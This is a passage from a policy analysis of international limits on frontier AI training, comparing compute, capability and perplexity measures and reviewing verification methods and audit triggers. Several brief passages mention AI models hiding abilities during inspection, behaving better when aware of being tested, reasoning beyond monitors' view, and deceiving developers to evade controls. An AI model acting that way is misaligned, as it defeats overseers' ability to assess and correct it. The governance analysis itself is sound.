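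Tiered limits reduce the harm from developers keeping training runs just below a threshold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run just below the ban threshold still needs approval, and a run small enough to avoid approval is at least 100 times smaller than any banned run.

### Revising the limits and restricting research

Supporters of compute limits reply that a treaty can lower them as algorithms improve. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the parties can change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Its governing council would initially include only the United States and China, because a small group can change the rules more quickly. But either country might resist a cut that hurt its own companies. The treaty could instead lower the limit every year by default, so that it would keep falling even if the council deadlocked.

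A treaty can lower its limit only so far, because each cut brings smaller sites within its scope. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limit falls.

The draft therefore also restricts research, to slow the algorithmic progress that loosens the limit. It would forbid algorithmic work that leads towards superintelligence and work that makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would look for breaches by interviewing researchers and listening to whistleblowers. A restriction on research is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because developing a good idea may take only a few people and leave little physical trace. It could also block harmless work, since the same algorithm can make a dangerous model possible and a useful one cheaper.

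### Tested capabilities and estimated risk

A limit on tested capabilities avoids the problem of better algorithms, because it applies to what a model can do regardless of how much compute its developer used. The measure could be a test of one dangerous ability, such as breaking into networks, or a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4 on that version, and that an unreleased model from November 2026 scored 186.3. A limit that applied only to public models would not have covered the stronger one.

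Developers learn a model's test score only after they have trained the model, when someone could already steal or misuse it. Scores can also be very imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that would take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests could hardly show where its ability ended, and nobody could have told whether it complied with a 24-hour limit.

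Tests may also exaggerate ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models do much worse on messy real work than on neat tests. This error would make a treaty more cautious, but it would also give developers a reason to dispute an unwelcome result.

Estimated risk is the measure closest to what the parties care about. A treaty could forbid any model with more than, say, a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model could help with a serious attack at 50%, the chance that someone tries at 2%, and the chance that the safeguards fail at 10%. The result is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is over the limit. If the developer halves each guess, it gets 1 in 8,000 and may proceed, and no inspector could prove that the lower guesses were dishonest.

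Experts disagree too much to settle the matter. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A risk estimate still gives auditors something to question, but it is a weak basis for a numerical limit.

### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%. The product of the three is 1/64, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, which is 4. This is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the correct token a probability of 50% every time would have a perplexity of 2.

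Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The loss is 1.39 for the first model in the example and 0.69 for the better one. Developers measure it on text kept out of the training data.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on perplexity "and other measurements." Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

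Pachocki mainly argues that new abilities have appeared, often unexpectedly, as the loss fell. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps, and a model at about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop developers before they reach an ability that nobody has written a test for.

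Perplexity also reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms, which a compute limit doesn't. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman followed with a broader proposal. OpenAI would let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. A treaty would need to specify where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would follow a breach. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post specifies none of these.

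Comparing developers is difficult too. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but a developer would still score better if its training data resembled the passage. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

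### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures in 机器之心's report combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

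| OpenAI model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not measure progress outside pre-training, but the table shows how serious that omission is. METR also found that OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, while capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much.

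Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse without making the finished product less capable, for example by changing the last part of pre-training or training the model partly on a different objective. This wouldn't hurt sales, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. To get a lower capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about what it can do. This argument is convincing for companies but not for armies, which have no customers and could build a model that hides its ability during an inspection.

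Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. If a task rewards the wrong behaviour by mistake, more training on it makes the model worse. Anthropic's larger models did better on its automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better: Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because it covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

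OpenAI's opposite worry has some support too. Models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects that better models will also make better monitors. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another of Anthropic's points, that developers could use a pause in pre-training to find better training methods. They might then advance faster once the limit rose.

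Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that the plan also includes auditors based inside the companies and a delay before a new model helps develop its successor. Several measures are harder to game than one, because a trick that worsens a model's loss doesn't lower its score on a hacking test. But using several gives the parties more to argue about when the measures disagree.

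Rival states could reduce those arguments by using each measure for a different decision. Compute is the best measure for deciding which runs need approval, because a government can declare it in advance and others can check it without handling the model. Capability tests are better for deciding whether a developer may continue training or use the model. Suppose a state gets approval for a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the finished model can break into well-protected networks. The treaty could forbid the state to use the model or train it further, even though the run stayed within its compute limit. This would require the state to let foreign testers examine the model, one of its most valuable secrets.

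## How can outsiders check that a limit is being kept?

Outsiders can check a limit on computing without examining the model, because chips take up space, use electricity and come from a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: making sure monitored chips aren't used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. A clean result at one site means little if the same state has another site that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use are only as effective as their coverage of the world's chips.

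### Checking a declared training run

The declared run in the earlier example uses 20,000 chips for 50 days at 40% utilisation, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the treaty limit of 10^26. The declaration gives the site, number of chips, dates and expected total. It also has to identify the program and the training data, preferably in a form that doesn't reveal them.

Inspectors then visit the site and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also proposes that they install security cameras, so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. The count puts a ceiling on how much computation the site can do. Running at full rated speed for 50 days, 20,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is within the limit. But many chips are faster when they use less precise numbers. If these chips doubled their speed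 that way, the ceiling would be 1.7 × 10^26, and inspectors could not rule out a breach from the count alone.

Electricity use gives a second check, since every operation takes energy. But the energy per operation depends on the type of numbers, the voltage and the data, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power meter could miss. In the worst case, the hidden work was 116% of what the chips could do at full speed on the declared type of work. Extra restrictions, including the inspectors' right to repeat the declared work under known conditions, reduced this to 5.9%.

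If those percentages held for the 20,000 chips, the meter alone could miss 1.0 × 10^26 operations, enough to break the 10^26 limit. With the extra restrictions, it could miss only about 5 × 10^24, and inspectors could conclude that the state had stayed within the limit.

### Recognising training from electricity use

Power readings can also show what kind of work a chip is doing, which matters if a treaty lets a state run finished models at a site but not train new ones there. Training produces a recognisable pattern. On a single chip, the current dips briefly each time the program updates the model's weights. Across a large cluster, power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second.

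When *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware methods in April, no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training gives false alarms. Four tests have appeared since. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into chips, which record power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around one chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a simulated meter on a whole building's supply. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a clamp on one chip, but to detect any departure from the declared work.

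| Test | Main result | Result against the hardest disguises | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | Detected 43–87% | Nine types of chip, in groups of up to eight |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Detected at least 96% of training in five-minute periods | Detected at least 87% over a full day | Simulated data |
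| Kimpson | Detected at least 99.9% of training | The same | One chip running a small model |

Small error rates add up at a large site. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted work. At that rate, it would flag about 3,000 chips in an innocent cluster of 100,000. The building-level meter gave a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so an innocent data centre would cause about three false alarms a day. Analysing a whole day's readings together reduced the simulated detector's false alarms to one run in 1,000.

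Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale experiments, the disguise that worked best against the building-level meter required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result, so a state using it would need roughly two to four times as much.

Kimpson recorded a chip doing its declared work and had a monitor flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day-long test, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the rate for a busy chip is uncertain. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 2,000 an hour at a site with 20,000 chips.

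The recordings are the weak point of this approach. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the monitor may raise the alarm almost constantly, which they will notice. If the operator gets forbidden training into the recordings, the monitor may learn to accept it and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and test the monitor afterwards with training they know about. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless scientific calculation rather than training.

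### Network traffic, saved records and repeated work

Data cables provide evidence that doesn't depend on electricity use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that reads all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. For each batch of data it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data is. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator can watch the same cable to confirm this. The operator must store the original data. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which compares it with the declared work.

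A random sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in a sample of k is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. That chance barely depends on the total number of records, so a larger data centre doesn't need a larger sample.

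The device exists only as a design. Its main weakness is that an operator could hide information in a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The operator could hide less if inspectors could reproduce the answers exactly.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler network control for sites where training is forbidden. Chips could exchange data freely within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly between groups. The site could still run models to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently train a large model across the groups. This protection may not last, because Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

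Inspectors can get the most detailed evidence about a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the operator saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used, and gives inspectors hashes of both so that nobody can change the records later without being detected. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, start from the saved weights, repeat the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets.

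If the operator saved a copy every half-hour, the 50-day run would have 2,400 intervals. If 1% of them were false, repeating 300 intervals would expose at least one false one about 95% of the time, but would take an eighth of the original computing. With a copy every minute, repeating 300 intervals would take only 0.4% of the original computing, but the operator would have to store 72,000 copies, or 72 petabytes if each is one terabyte. Repeated work may also differ slightly from the original, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and any tolerance for such differences leaves some room to cheat.

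Checking a sample can reveal false records but not work that the operator never recorded. Inspectors therefore also add up the chip time that the verified records account for and subtract it from the total. The declared run has a million chip-days. If the records account for 97% of them, the remaining 30,000 are enough for about 10^24 FLOP. That amount is negligible under a limit of 10^26, but it would break the ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A stricter limit therefore needs more complete records as well as more inspections.

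If doubts remain, inspectors can have the operator switch chips off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort because a monitored facility can cut power to all its chips from a single point. A shutdown also stops legitimate work, which is why better monitoring is valuable.

### Keeping track of new chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to track than most goods because few companies can make them. ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the processors need. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, according to Ansari.

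A treaty could give each chip an identity number at the factory and record its movements through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work even under a strict limit, because inspectors would follow every chip whatever the size of the cluster it joins. If tracking failed, the parties could stop production at the few plants involved. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today, and would be larger and easier to find than a secret data centre.

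Once installed, a chip could help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device can then answer in its place.

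*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes these timing checks as new but not invasive, and visits to count chips as established but invasive. It recommends developing such methods for export controls first, which would test them before a treaty depended on them.

Chip production may not stay this concentrated. Ansari estimates that the period when a few manufacturers can impose new hardware rules could end around 2032, or 2036 on more optimistic assumptions. New monitoring features inside chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which leaves little time to spare.

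### Finding undeclared chips

Tracking new chips doesn't reveal where the existing ones are. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more of the chips.

Chip ownership is easier to establish. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of a million H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in three days at 40% utilisation.

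Outsiders can find large data centres in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. This works for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the power that roughly 10,000 H100 chips need, and may fail for smaller ones.

| H100 chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size | 3 days | 10 months |
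| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 79 years |

(The times assume 40% utilisation.)

A facility too small for satellites to recognise could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP within a month, but would take years to reach 10^26. But several such sites could work together, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. A state could also do forbidden research on a small hidden cluster, then use the results in training on its monitored chips.

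The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study based on public images. Its classifier found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed four smaller ones, of between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the sites in the study weren't deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

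Electricity records are useful if the utility cooperates. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to examine individually. But millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a 0.1-megawatt data centre.

A secret facility needs builders, suppliers and technicians, who may notice what sensors miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. States could use these three soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

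Hidden chips matter most when a treaty begins. If the parties track all production from then on, a state can keep what it has already hidden but can't add to it.

### Readiness and secrecy

The table sorts the methods into three grades. It follows Ansari where possible and takes account of the later tests.

| Method | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | Usable now | The number and type of chips, and the layout of the site |
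| Building-level power meter | Usable now to find heavy computing, near-term to recognise training | When the site is busy |
| Clamp on a chip's power cables | Near-term | The kind of work, and possibly the model's design |
| Built-in chip sensors | Usable now if the operator is honest, still research if not | The kind of work |
| Hashes of network traffic | Still research | Hashes to inspectors, and some of the data to a secure facility |
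| Saved records and repeated work | Still research | Weights, data and code, to a trusted data centre |
| Chip registry | Near-term | How many chips each owner has |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | A chip's approximate location |
| Satellite images | Usable now for large sites | The outside of buildings |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Whatever staff know, including unrelated secrets |

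Built-in sensors get two grades because the operator's own software reads them and could report false values. A clamp owned by the inspectors avoids this problem, but the inspectors need access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence at the site.

Commercial secrets are most at risk when inspectors repeat the work, because they need the weights and training data to do so. A clamp could also reveal more than intended, since researchers have used power and magnetic signals to work out a model's design and even its weights. Less frequent readings would probably reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp found their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings per second, so inspectors may not need the most revealing data.

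Military secrecy is a different problem because an army may care less about hiding its training methods than about hiding the location and size of its data centres, which chip counts and registries reveal. In some of the race models, such information also makes a close race more dangerous.

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most tend to be the least mature. But greater access can often replace missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart had already pointed out in 2024. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre and watch its chips have less need for tamper-proof sensors, but the host has to let them see more.

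### Why chip monitoring can't confirm safety tests

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not show whether a developer ran its safety tests. Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 10,000 questions and the model processes 10,000 tokens for each. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 2 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the declared training run. The 20,000 chips could finish in under three seconds. Power readings during the test would also resemble those during any other use of the model, so they would not reveal whether the test had been skipped.

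If a developer declares that it ran a particular test and saves the records, inspectors could check the claim by running the test again and comparing the scores. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a separate problem from checking compute, because inspectors must know that they have the right model and that neither side can steal the other's secrets. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even their owner can't read, which might eventually provide both assurances. Ansari judges that this technology still needs research before a treaty could rely on it.

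Confirming a score doesn't prove that the test was good, that the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, or that managers acted on a worrying result. OpenAI's executives reportedly refused to delay tests when staff warned about poor monitoring, and counting chips could not have revealed that. Outsiders can learn about such decisions only from internal documents, test records and the people involved, so a treaty needs audits as well as monitoring.

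## What should set off an audit?

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that each audit brings interviews, document requests and follow-up tasks that take staff away from safety and engineering. A treaty therefore can't require audits of everything. It has to define what triggers one, though every kind of trigger will miss some problems.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can suppress it | Main cost |
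|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed threshold | Large declared projects, before they start | Dangerous models that need little computing | The developer, by splitting a run or understating its size | Audits of many harmless projects |
| Fixed date | A slow decline in security or management | Anything that begins and ends between audits | Almost nobody, since a missed audit is obvious | Preparation, even when nothing has changed |
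| Event | New runs, releases and accidents | Incidents that nobody notices | The developer, by calling an incident minor | Extra work at the busiest times |
| Mismatch | False declarations | Cheating within the margin of error | The operator, by supplying poor data | False alarms |
| Staff report | Skipped tests and ignored warnings | Breaches known only to a few loyal people | The employer or the state, through threats | Mistaken or malicious reports |
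| Random selection | A share of everything declared | Most individual breaches | Whoever controls the draw | Many audits that find nothing |
| Challenge by another state | Suspected hidden sites | Whatever foreign intelligence doesn't know | A government with a veto, or an accuser afraid of retaliation | Diplomatic conflict |

### A threshold below the limit

A threshold can trigger an audit before training begins, because developers can calculate in advance how much computing a run will need. The threshold should be well below the limit it protects. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits on AI. A 1990 protocol let each side inspect the site of any test the other planned above 35 kilotons, and measure the explosion on site if the planned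 yield was above 50. A state would have had to understate the planned yield by a factor of more than four to exceed the cap without an inspection.

At the same ratio, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have an audit trigger of about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The 50-day run from the earlier example, at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would then be audited even though it is legal.

The trigger also has to keep up with better algorithms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and would let an official in the Commerce Department raise that figure but not lower it. As algorithms improve, the law would miss increasingly capable models. The act is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and shows that it went to committee in July.

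### The conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and then proposes a conditional treaty based on a compute threshold. A developer may continue above the threshold unless an audit finds an unacceptable risk. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, bans training runs above its upper threshold regardless of what an audit finds.

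The process has three stages:

- National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, set the threshold and revise it. Scholefield and colleagues name no figure. The proposals they reviewed start regulation at levels between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.
- A developer above the threshold undergoes audits of its models, its security and its governance. The institutes or other public bodies test each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could do the other two audits.
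- If the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty must make sure that its development is paused.

The treaty would ideally cover military projects. It makes no exception for an international research laboratory, though several other proposals would let such a laboratory train larger models than anyone else. The tests take place during development, so they could expose a danger before the developer's own staff start using the model.

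However, the wording leaves a gap when an audit is inconclusive, as many will be. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a pause follows only if they determine that it does, and an inconclusive audit meets neither standard. Scholefield and colleagues themselves relay the argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

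The institutes could also be lenient. Security rules may stop foreigners from examining a country's most sensitive models, so each institute might have to test its own country's models and accept the others' results. A government that fears losing a race has a reason to want a favourable result.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. These limits would protect developers from an indefinite ban based on an old suspicion, but they would also let work resume if the government couldn't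 assess the risk in time, which was the problem with the deadlines for drug reviews.

### Fixed dates and random draws

An Illinois law passed in 2026 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The FRONTIER Act would introduce annual audits nationally for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

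An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as security practices, but it lets the company know when to behave well. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this problem in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. In their simulation, a company reports a figure in each of 12 rounds and an auditor checks some of the figures. They programmed one version of the company to report honestly when it expected a check and to exaggerate by five percentage points otherwise.

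Audits on a published schedule never found a discrepancy. Choosing the rounds at random didn't help if the company saw the list in advance. Adding audits after a suspicious result also failed, because the audited rounds never looked suspicious. The company lost its advantage only when the auditor kept the random draw secret.

Keeping the audit schedule secret can make misreporting much harder to hide. Suppose an auditor checks 4 months out of 12 and a company misreports in 8. If the schedule is public, the company can misreport in the 8 unchecked months without being caught. If it is secret, the company escapes only if all 4 checks fall in its 4 honest months, a 1 in 495 chance. The simulation doesn't show how often real companies behave this way, since Burnat and Davidson wrote the strategies themselves.

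There is better evidence that random inspections change behaviour in practice. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the study found no sign that they hurt employment or sales.

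Inspections were assigned at random, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the study of companies that strain to meet profit forecasts. But the inspectors were looking for visible hazards and could impose fines, while a skipped AI test leaves little to see. The study also measures only what happened after an inspection, so it would not show any improvement that the fear of inspection caused at other workplaces.

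Arms control treaties have used annual quotas to similar effect. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The inspecting side chose the site and didn't have to accuse anyone of a breach, so the host had to keep every site compliant. With a quota, both sides also know in advance how much intrusion to expect. Quotas still depend on continued cooperation. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

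Random selection can also make a visit less intrusive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. They would not need to look at the rest of the site.

Rival states can make the draw jointly, since each would suspect the other of rigging it. Suppose there are 200 declared runs. Each side secretly picks a number from 1 to 200 and publishes a hash of it, with random digits added to prevent guessing. Both then reveal their numbers, say 137 and 94. The total is 231, which is over 200, so they subtract 200 and select run 31. Neither side can steer the result, because each chose its number before seeing the other's. A side that dislikes the outcome could refuse to reveal its number, so the treaty should treat a refusal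 as a reason for an audit.

### Events and the size of a change

A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger an audit because it can make an earlier one obsolete. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* adds two more triggers, unexpected gains in capability and newly discovered ways to trick a model past its safeguards.

The main weakness of event-based triggers is that the developer usually learns of the event first and decides how to classify it. In July 2026, the OpenAI leaders who dealt with a security incident did not know how significant it was and let the tests resume. If the trigger had depended on their judgment, no audit would have followed.

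A written definition leaves less to judgment. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The bill would require developers to report these incidents to the Commerce Department, but deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A treaty could use the same list to trigger audits, but if every report led to a full audit, staff would have a reason to classify incidents as minor. The treaty could limit the audit to the incident itself when the developer reports it within a few days.

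Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of checks to how fast each part of a company changes:

| Speed of change | Examples | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, security, rules for approving a release | In-depth audit every six or twelve months |
| In steps | Training runs, releases, incidents | Review after each event |
| Constant | A model's behaviour in use, its settings, how people use it | Automated monitoring that raises an alert |

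Auditors would list the conditions their conclusions depend on, such as the version of the model and its safeguards. If one of these changed materially, the developer's certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the change. This is more efficient than repeating the whole audit on a fixed date, but it requires a rule for which changes matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI model should require a new certificate.

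The FRONTIER Act shows how hard such a rule is to write. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is circular, because people need the definition to know when an assessment is necessary. The bill gives examples, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, and leaves the criteria to regulations due within 180 days of enactment. As worded, the definition also seems to leave out further training of a model that only the developer's staff use.

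Small changes can also add up. Suppose a treaty requires a new audit when an update raises a model's capability score by at least 5 points, and a developer makes six updates that each add 3. No audit follows, although the model has gained 18 points. If the treaty instead measured gains from the last audited version, the second update would trigger an audit.

A capability score can't be the only audit trigger, because the developer learns it after training is done. The developer knows the amount of extra training compute earlier, but that amount doesn't reflect abilities a model can gain from new software tools without further training. The safest rule would require an audit when any one of these measures passes its threshold.

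Scher and colleagues avoid having to define a large change by having the coalition's technical body approve a list of minor modifications before a monitored run begins. The developer may make these as long as it reports them. Such a list is easier to apply than a general definition, but a long training run needs many adjustments that nobody foresaw, and harmless ones might have to wait for approval.

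### When declarations and measurements disagree

A mismatch between a declaration and a measurement is the most direct evidence that the declaration is false. Measurements are never exact, so a treaty has to specify how large a mismatch must be to set off an audit and how quickly inspectors should find it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has standards for how much missing material inspectors should detect and how soon. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb, set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The detection time, within which inspectors aim to notice that this much is missing, is about one month for weapon-ready material, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for material such as natural uranium, which needs much more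 work.

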